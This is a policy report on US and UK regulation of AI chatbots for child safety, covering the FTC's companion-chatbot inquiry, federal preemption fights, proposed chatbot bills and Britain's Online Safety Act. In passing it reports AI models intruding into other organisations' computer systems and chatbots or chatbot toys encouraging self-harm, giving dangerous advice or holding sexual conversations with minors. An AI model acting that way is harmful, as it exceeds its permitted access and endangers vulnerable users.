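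The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an FTC order. According to the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the agency used to obtain most of its refunds for fraud victims under another section of the Act. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2021 that this section did not authorise such payments. The commissioners accept the ruling but want Congress to restore the power.

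General rules under Section 5 take years to write, and Congress has already blocked an ambitious one meant to protect children. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to young children and banning advertisements aimed at the youngest. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using its authority over unfair practices to adopt that rule or a similar one on children's advertising. A rule on chatbots' conversations would differ from one on advertising, but the episode gives commissioners a reason to wait for clear instructions from Congress.

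COPPA, the children's privacy law, allows large fines for a first violation. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes TikTok's August 2026 settlement as one of the largest under that law. But Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine were all too old for COPPA to protect, and its data rules do not govern what a chatbot tells a younger child.

### Caution about companions, subpoenas about hacking

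In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to publish the report "sometime next year". He praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI but said federal regulators needed to understand the market before bringing their own cases, rather than "learn about the market through enforcement".

Ferguson has a legal reason for this order of events. To prove deception, the agency has to know what consumers expected from a chatbot, and the companies' documents may show that. A badly prepared case could also let a court rule broadly that chatbots' replies are protected speech.

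In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, alleging risks and harm to young users. Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the referral partly on First Amendment grounds. No lawsuit appears to have followed. Eight months after the announcement, Snap received one of the 6(b) orders. The FTC's staff had evidently learned enough about at least one chatbot to recommend a case before the study began, so the lack of cases also reflects a change in what the commission's leaders think the law allows.

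Most of the AI cases Ferguson's commission has pursued involve false claims about what a product can do. It took action against Workado, whose tool for detecting AI-written text was allegedly no more accurate than a coin flip, and finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. The testimony presents that decision as reassurance to the AI industry that the agency would stop "needlessly burdening lawful innovation". FTC orders typically last 20 years, but the Rytr order lasted about one because a new majority disagreed with the legal theory behind it.

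The FTC moved faster after AI models broke into other organisations' systems. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands, each more than 50 pages long, sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began that summer.

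These demands are separate from the companion study, and Anthropic was not among the study's seven companies. Unlike a 6(b) order, which collects information for a report, a civil investigative demand collects evidence for a possible lawsuit. The FTC might still find misleading claims about child safety, since the new investigation covers marketing. But a series of computer intrusions prompted that investigation, and the FTC has announced no comparable one into the teenagers' deaths.

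### AI toys

The FTC case that came closest to involving an AI toy was against Apitor, which makes a robot toy that connects to the internet through an app. In September 2025 the agency alleged that Apitor had let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor could not pay. The case was about location data, so it set no standard for what a talking toy may say to a child.

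On 12 March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand, who supported the 6(b) study, asked the FTC to also act on toys with built-in chatbots, whose makers had not received orders. In tests, some plush toys had told users where to find knives or how to light a match, and a toy rabbit had held sexually explicit conversations. The senators wanted the agency to investigate claims that such toys teach children or meet their "emotional needs", and to ask a court to stop deceptive marketing while a case was pending. They also asked it to check whether the toys broke COPPA, which applies more clearly to toys than to ChatGPT because many of the toys are plainly aimed at children under 13.

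The FTC has not announced a case in response, but Amazon has already acted. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to remove AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon then removed products from at least eight brands, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Amazon says that sellers of AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

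As with violent video games in the 1990s, a large retailer can restrict a product much sooner than a regulator can. But Fairplay said that Amazon had missed some toys and had not explained how it would approve new ones. Amazon can also change its policy at any time, and its decision does not stop anyone from selling the same toys elsewhere.

### What happened after the social media study

An earlier 6(b) study suggests that the chatbot report might take years to appear and describe outdated practices when it does. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Snap and Twitter, to explain how they collected data, chose advertisements and treated children. The staff report appeared in September 2024. It was based largely on the companies' practices in 2019 and 2020, before Twitter was sold and renamed X.

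In the report, the staff criticized companies for collecting huge amounts of personal data, which some could keep indefinitely. Many companies claimed to have no users under 13 because their rules barred children that young, and most treated teenagers much like adults. The staff recommended a federal privacy law and new protections for teenagers, but Congress has passed neither.

Later events are hard to trace to the report. The FTC finished revising its COPPA rule four months afterwards, but it had begun that review in 2019 and proposed the changes in 2023. The Justice Department had already sued TikTok over children's privacy the month before publication, after the FTC checked whether the company was obeying an earlier settlement. Staff working on these matters may have learned from the study, but it imposed no obligations on companies.

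The FTC can finish a narrower study faster. It sent orders about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024, and the FTC (2025) published the staff report a year later. Ferguson told MLex that 6(b) studies usually take about five years, and that he had chosen the chatbot companies selectively to avoid describing an industry that no longer existed. A report in 2027 would come between 16 and 27 months after the chatbot orders, well under the five years he described as usual.

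Character.AI, one of the seven companies in the inquiry, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data.

### How useful the inquiry has been

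The FTC's most lasting contribution in the Character.AI bankruptcy comes from its past enforcement orders rather than from a study. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) explains that the states cited such orders when they asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. One was a 2022 order against WW International and its children's weight-loss app, Kurbo, which required the companies to destroy data they had collected from children under 13 and any algorithms built with it. A similar order against the photo app Everalbum covered models built with biometric data. If a company deletes users' conversations but keeps a model trained on them, it still profits from having collected them.

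The FTC's study of companion chatbots could help in such disputes because the agency asked all seven companies how they used personal information from conversations. So far, the answers are not public. The states had to raise the issue in court shortly before an auction scheduled for 1 December, without a published federal account of what Character.AI had done with children's data.

The documents and the staff's knowledge should remain at the agency after a change of chairman. Meador wrote that if later, targeted investigations found violations, the commission "should not hesitate to act". Whether it acts will depend on very few commissioners. Only Ferguson and Meador remained on the five-member commission by April 2026, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), from a Senate hearing. The agency's AI priorities can also shift. In July it asked for public comments on a proposed policy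 about AI chatbots, which PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as a response to alleged political bias.

The study covers companies' business models and testing as well as suicide, but it concentrates on children. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand raised the risk to older adults in their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*. They described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real person. Reuters had reported his death on the same day it reported on the company's guidelines on children.

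An Axios reporter wrote in *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, published the day the FTC announced the orders, that not much might change unless the agency pursued particular conduct by a company. That has been largely right about federal action. The inquiry was at most one of several pressures behind Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. For now the inquiry substitutes for federal rules, but it could become a basis for them if the FTC publishes figures that legislators can use or brings cases from what it has learned. Ferguson told MLex he hoped the report would help Congress and state legislators decide what to do about chatbots, but many of the new state laws will be in force before the report can show whether they address the right problems.

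## Congress and the attempt to override state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their new chatbot laws. Concern for children helped to defeat it. Since then the White House and members of both parties have looked for other ways to preempt state AI laws, but none had succeeded by early December 2026. After the 2025 defeat, supporters of preemption began to exempt child safety laws, and later they offered new federal protections for children in exchange for a pause on state AI laws.

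### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. He and other supporters argued that American companies could not compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. His version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that regulated AI would have risked losing funds.

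Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a sponsor of the stalled children's online safety bill KOSA, first tried to negotiate. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any duty on a chatbot company burdens an AI system, so companies could have used that phrase to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect.

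Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed federal protections such as KOSA. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The margin was wider than the real opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose. Child safety was only one of several reasons to vote that way. Republican governors did not want to give up their powers, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium. But child safety gave conservative senators a reason their voters would easily understand for opposing the White House. The vote also left states free to regulate AI for purposes unrelated to children.

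### An exemption for child safety

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some broadband funding.

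The order also directed White House officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. The draft had to exempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, as well as certain rules on data centres and on how states buy and use AI. Supporters of preemption could now tell parents that their state's chatbot law would stay in force.

The child-safety exemption applied only to the law that officials were to recommend to Congress. The order's instructions on lawsuits and funding had no such exemption. The order also did not define child safety, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption does not cover rules such as the suicide protocol that California's SB 243 requires for users of every age.

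The administration's tolerance did not extend to Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill that would have required developers of the most capable models to publish plans for both public safety and child protection. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill outright, despite the child-protection requirement, and the bill died. The privacy lawyer David Stauss says in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) that the administration helped to kill bills in states including Utah and Florida.

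### The bargains of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how companies use or deploy them. Most chatbot laws concern deployment, so most would have survived. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, but did not explain how that differed from preempting them.

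In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that harmed teenagers one at a time might never meet that definition, which is one reason the sponsors could leave child safety to the states.

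Groups worried about catastrophic risk still used child safety to attack the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. The draft would have left most of those state laws alone, which weakens his complaint. But some rules are hard to classify as governing either development or use. One group had asked California to bar companies from training models on children's conversations, and a company could argue that such a ban regulates development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act.

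The White House was meanwhile offering the Senate a more direct exchange. According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, it proposed a package that would block state AI regulation for three years and enact three online safety measures: KOSA, a federal age-verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. Blackburn led the work on the text. The package was close to what she had asked for when she left the 2025 deal, since she had objected to blocking state regulation before Congress passed KOSA.

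The offer was tempting for parents who had campaigned for KOSA since 2022. But KOSA was written for social media and similar platforms, and the package would have made states wait three years to adopt new rules on unrelated matters such as AI hiring tools or frontier models. Free-speech groups also objected to the package because they opposed the online safety bills themselves. The package had not become law by December.

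By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger bill than the June draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks among Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not published any text, so it was unclear how many state laws they meant to displace.

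In 2025, supporters of preemption offered the states little in return beyond exemptions, but by September 2026 they were discussing federal powers that no state had. Children's deaths had little to do with this part of the bargain, which Cruz described as addressing biological and nuclear threats.

### Five ways to regulate children's chatbots

Congress also considered several bills specifically to protect children. All are based on the premise that chatbots can endanger minors, but they differ on whether the government, parents or companies should decide what a minor may use.

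| Bill | Main mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors and creates crimes for the worst conduct | Approved 22–0 by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts for children and parental consent for teenagers | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee in August |
| KIDS Act | Requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms, and parental controls that extend to chatbots | Passed by the House in June |
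| Youth AI Privacy Act | Bans advertising to minors through chatbots and limits chatbots' memory of them | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee in August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Sets safety, privacy and parental-control duties for chatbot companies | Introduced in June, with several ideas since added to the CHATBOT Act |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the GUARD Act, the strictest of the five. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit exchanges with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Senator Warner's office (2026) adds that AI companions would have to tell users of every age that they are not human and hold no professional credentials. Bereaved parents watched the committee vote. Hawley read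 out testimony from families before the vote, according to Medill, Northwestern University's student news service.

The original bill could have covered nearly any chatbot. The committee's version focuses on companion chatbots, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes as systems designed to simulate emotional or interpersonal interactions. The change removes the serious objection that the bill would keep teenagers from using homework assistants. But like Oregon's law, the new version leaves unclear whether it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

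Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz would let parents decide instead. Under their CHATBOT Act, a child could use a chatbot only through a parent-controlled account. A teenager could have a separate account if a parent agreed, but its settings would stay at the most protective level (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that parents could use a family account to limit time and memory, turn off notifications and rewards, block payments, and receive a full record of the minor's conversations.

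The bill also has rules that do not depend on parents. According to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors or showing them obscene material. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services, and notify the parent if the minor had a family account. California's Adam's Law lets companies connect the child to a crisis line instead of telling a parent, so the federal rule could be stricter for family accounts.

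Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act addresses chatbots' memory. At the August committee meeting, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot remember more, for example to help a child learn a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory put children at risk (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). OpenAI's argument about California's bill was much the same as Cruz's.

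A 16-year-old would have different options under these bills. The GUARD Act would bar her from a companion app even if her parents approved. Under the CHATBOT Act, she could use the app with a parent's consent, and if her family linked their accounts, her mother could read everything she wrote. Markey's bill would let her use the app, but it could not show her advertising and would face limits on what information it could retain.

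Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff announced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) says the bill responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. Curtis's office later credited Cruz with including several of the bill's ideas in the CHATBOT Act, so the SAFE KIDS Act probably has its best chance of becoming law as part of that bill.

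### What would happen to stricter state laws

The KIDS Act shows how much votes in Congress can depend on preemption. In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version that would have displaced stricter state laws, with only Republican votes. In June, the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, rewrote it. Pallone called the new version "a floor, not the ceiling", meaning that states could still go further, including by imposing a duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House then passed it 267 to 117 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

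The compromise also added privacy protections, so the change to preemption may not explain all the new support. The new support is still some evidence that legislators won't accept every limit on the states just because a bill is about children.

In the Senate, KOSA's supporters opposed the KIDS Act because it has no duty of care. Blackburn called it "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that social media companies could use the bill to defend themselves against lawsuits by families. A law that lets states pass stricter rules may still help a company in court if the company can argue that following a weak federal standard shows it was careful.

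The other four bills appear less likely to displace state laws. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised the CHATBOT Act in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* and asked Congress to bar states from going further than any federal chatbot law, which suggests that the bill does not clearly do so already. When Congress does not say that it is overriding the states, courts usually displace a state rule only if a company cannot obey both laws or the state rule obstructs the federal one. A company could obtain a parent's consent under the CHATBOT Act and still obey California's rules on time limits and audits. The general AI proposals threaten state laws more, mainly those that do not concern children.

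### Age checks and reading a teenager's chats

The Commerce Committee approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and Markey's bill by voice vote on 5 August, along with a study of AI toys. The committee split 15 to 13 along party lines over the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites check visitors' ages and so require adults to prove theirs. It has to vote on that bill again because too few senators were present.

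Civil-liberties groups think the chatbot bills would lead to the same checks. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, from the Reason Foundation, objects that the bill would bar companies from accepting a typed birth date, so adults would have to hand over government IDs or biometric data to use a covered chatbot. It adds that this would end anonymous use and create records that thieves could steal. The KIDS Act does not require age verification, but Joe Mullin of the EFF wrote that services would collect more age information anyway, to avoid liability for teenagers they failed to identify.

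These groups also object that the GUARD Act overrides parents who *want* their child to use a companion. Such parents may be few, but a family might reasonably think a chatbot helps an isolated or disabled teenager to practise conversation. The CHATBOT Act leaves this decision to parents, but *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls the bill a one-size-fits-all mandate. The EFF concedes that parents of teenagers could decline a family account, but says they would still have to go through the consent process. Companies would then have to verify that the adult was the teenager's parent, which is harder than checking an age.

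A full record of conversations is the most intrusive of the proposed controls. A parent would learn from an alert under California's law that a child was in danger, but a full record could also reveal the child's sexuality or complaints about the parent. Some teenagers would stop asking a chatbot about such things, which may be what some supporters want, but they might not ask an adult instead. According to K-12 Dive, the Center for Democracy and Technology renewed the censorship objection to KOSA and told the committee that the bill would harm disabled young people as well as LGBTQ+ ones.

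The sponsors have answered the companies better than they have answered these groups. In his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, Senator Blumenthal says social media taught Congress not to rely on companies that ask for trust. When companies called KOSA's safeguards too complicated, Blackburn told them "we don't believe you". Both replies are fair to companies that have broken promises, but neither addresses what will happen to a scan of an adult's passport. Cruz does address the CHATBOT Act's critics by arguing that parents should be in charge, though he assumes that parents and teenagers have the same interests. The case for checking ages is stronger when a ban depends on it, as in the GUARD Act, which would achieve little if a 13-year-old could type in a false birth date.

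### Whether child safety helps or displaces wider AI rules

Campaigners for general AI regulation disagree about whether the attention to child safety helps them. Some expect it to lead to wider rules. Others fear that it will use up legislators' time, or that exempting child-safety laws from preemption will make it acceptable to preempt all other state AI laws.

The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risks, and their history offers little evidence that children's deaths led to them. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in September 2024, some weeks before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. He then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53, signed in September 2025, drew on their report. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed the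 RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before the Raines sued OpenAI, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028.

Child safety helped the California and New York frontier-model laws less directly. A ten-year moratorium would probably have stopped both states from enforcing them, and the senators who removed it were defending child-safety laws, among others. As long as Congress considered one rule for all state AI laws, a senator could not vote to preempt the little-known frontier-model laws without also voting to preempt popular child-safety laws. An exemption for child-safety laws removes that obstacle.

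The two causes also share some supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists as supporters Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which campaign on the risks of advanced AI, along with the American Federation of Teachers and conservative groups such as Concerned Women for America. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, and Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised in Trahan's state against her draft. Working with conservatives on chatbots may help the two AI groups when they need Republican votes against preemption. The list does not show that it has, however, because an organisation can support the CHATBOT Act and still oppose rules on frontier models.

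In the one clear case of children's bills delaying wider ones, Cruz cancelled a committee meeting on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The delay was short, and by September he was negotiating over catastrophic risks. A complaint from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations may matter more in the long run. Liu reports that they criticised the August package for lacking enforceable federal rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. No bereaved parents are advocating for bills on those subjects, which is what Birkland's work on focusing events would predict.

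There is little sign that chatbot laws crowded out frontier-model laws in states whose legislators were already interested in AI. California enacted SB 53, a frontier-model law, and its first chatbot law two weeks apart, and New York passed both kinds. But at least fifteen states have chatbot laws, while the June draft's sponsors named only three with frontier-model laws. This gap does not prove crowding out, because the other states might not have regulated frontier models anyway.

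Polls suggest that the public supports regulating AI even when child safety is not the stated reason. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on children's use of technology, found voters opposed to the moratorium by about three to one. Neither survey measured whether these preferences would affect how people vote. A story about a particular child may matter more to politicians because it turns a weak preference into a reason to act.

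The fear that exempting child-protection laws would make preemption acceptable is accurate mainly as a description of strategy. Blackburn and Cruz tried such an exemption in June 2025, the executive order adopted one, and the June 2026 draft achieved something similar by sparing state laws on the use of AI. The strategy has not won enough votes, and every attempt has failed. The offer of federal rules on the most capable models has brought some Democrats into the negotiations. If a federal law with such rules replaces the states' frontier laws, regulation could become stronger. A weak federal law that exempts child-protection laws would be the worst outcome for people who want general rules.

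### After the November elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count in which Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The new members take office in January, and bills that have not passed by then expire, including all five on chatbots.

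Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the Democrats' victory has disrupted Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, but preemption may return in another form. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks candidates backed by AI-safety donors did well enough to make legislators less afraid of the industry's money, though he doubts that AI decided many votes. His timetable looks optimistic because President Trump would still have to sign the law and Bracy describes Democrats as divided between progressives who want to curb superintelligent AI and moderates who find the debate too populist.

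Pallone, who wrote the KIDS Act's floor for state laws, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would give him a large say in the next version. Senators are trying to pass one child-protection measure before the session ends, through the annual defence bill. Republicans had wanted to use the previous year's defence bill for preemption. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

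Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced a separate bill on 16 November to stop companies from forcing claims by children harmed online into private arbitration. They were responding to cases against the gaming platform Roblox, but the bill could also affect families suing chatbot companies, whose terms of use can contain similar arbitration clauses.

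## Britain's Online Safety Act and its reach over chatbots

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The inquest took almost five years to reach a conclusion, partly because her family struggled to get data from the companies. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content", which had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Coroners do not decide liability, so Meta did not have to pay anything. But Walker officially found that online content had contributed to a teenager's death, and no court has yet made such a finding about a chatbot.

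Parliament passed the Online Safety Act 13 months later, though work on it had begun before Molly died. The government published a consultation paper on internet safety in October 2017. The following year Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed that platforms should owe their users a duty of care. In January 2019 Molly's father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly about what she had seen on Instagram, and that April a government white paper adopted the duty of care. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the white paper, said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that he chose this over a list of dos and don'ts because he thought a list would be "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it".

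A draft bill followed in May 2021 and the full bill in March 2022. By the time of the coroner's conclusion that September, a change of prime minister had stalled the bill. In November ministers dropped a planned duty on content that is legal but harmful to adults, but kept the equivalent duty for children, which would have been very hard to abandon so soon after the inquest. They also added a crime of encouraging serious self-harm. Bereaved parents later won a power for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain a dead child's data for a coroner. The Act received royal assent in October 2023. Cavers credited the elixir deaths with adding one provision to the 1938 drug law, and Molly's death seems to have had a similar effect on a law that was already coming.

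### How the Act works

The Act's main duties apply to search services and to user-to-user services, where people can see what others post. Separate rules cover sites that publish their own pornography. A social network must assess how likely its users are to meet illegal content. If children are likely to use the network, it must also assess the risk that they will meet lawful content that could harm them. It must then take proportionate steps against the risks it has found. Ofcom's codes of practice list suitable measures. A company that follows the code counts as complying, but it may use other methods if it can show that they meet the duty.

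Services must prevent children from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows such material must use "highly effective" age assurance, so asking for a birth date is not enough. Ofcom's accepted methods include facial age estimation, photo identification and credit-card checks. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) gives the starting dates as January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and July 2025 for user-to-user pornography services. Social networks also had to comply from July 2025.

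Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a service's payments or block it in Britain. The Act gives families no right to sue.

Most American chatbot statutes set out duties in their text, so only the legislature can update them. In Britain, Ofcom can revise its codes whenever it finds a new risk. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger measures on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that they also cover AI-generated material. Ofcom sent ministers the draft amendments the same day, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).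 Parliament can reject such changes but need not pass another Act to approve them.

The Act also requires Ofcom to report on content that harms children at least every three years, as the first of these reports, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), explains. Ofcom therefore has to return to the subject even if the public has lost interest.

A general duty gives the regulator wide discretion, however, and the Act's architects think Ofcom has used it timidly. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that Ofcom had concentrated on what the Act specifically mentioned, such as age verification and takedown systems. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, accused Ofcom of misreading the Act by denying that platforms must look for illegal content before anyone complains. These witnesses have an obvious reason to blame the regulator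 instead of their law. But Woods's observation is a problem for supporters of duties of care, who expect such duties to cover more than the legislature lists.

### The chatbots the Act missed

Parliament designed these duties before most people had used a chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the Act: users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other; it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers; and it cannot generate pornographic content.

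An app that lets people build a chatbot character and share it with others, as Character.AI does, is a user-to-user service, so the Act covers what the character says. If a company instead wrote a single companion character and offered it in an app with no sharing and no web search, the company would have no duties under the Act to a 14-year-old who talked to it every night. Even sexual conversations might not change this, because the Act's definition of pornography excludes content that consists only of text.

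ChatGPT falls between these examples. Ofcom admitted in November 2025 that such chatbots occupy a grey area, according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*. ChatGPT can search the web, so it falls at least partly under the rules for search services, but those rules were meant for search results. A long private conversation like those described in the *Raine* complaint might involve no searching.

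Ofcom first tried to clarify the position in an open letter of 8 November 2024, which DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024) describes as a warning to companies. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* lists the incidents behind the letter, including Sewell Setzer's death in Florida. Users had also made chatbots that imitated dead British children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a murdered 16-year-old. Ofcom could only explain how the existing law applied, because it has no power to extend its own remit.

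### What ministers and Parliament did in 2026

Ofcom was already helping the government consider changes when, in January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X because it is a user-to-user service. But RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's warning that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet "are not generally in scope". CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, says the Grok scandal led the government to seek powers to "move fast" to close the loophole.

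In February the government said it would do so by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendment let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act "in relation to illegal AI-generated content", according to Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. This power is very broad but applies only to illegal content. It suits the Grok case, since sexual images of children are illegal however someone makes them. The teenagers' deaths fit much less well, because a chatbot breaks no law by telling a child it loves her or discouraging her from seeing her friends.

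Baroness Kidron, who helped shape the original Act, objected in the Lords that the amendment did not define a chatbot and failed to address harms to children (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She added that a child entrapped by a chatbot would have nowhere to turn. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police cannot pursue a chatbot as a perpetrator.

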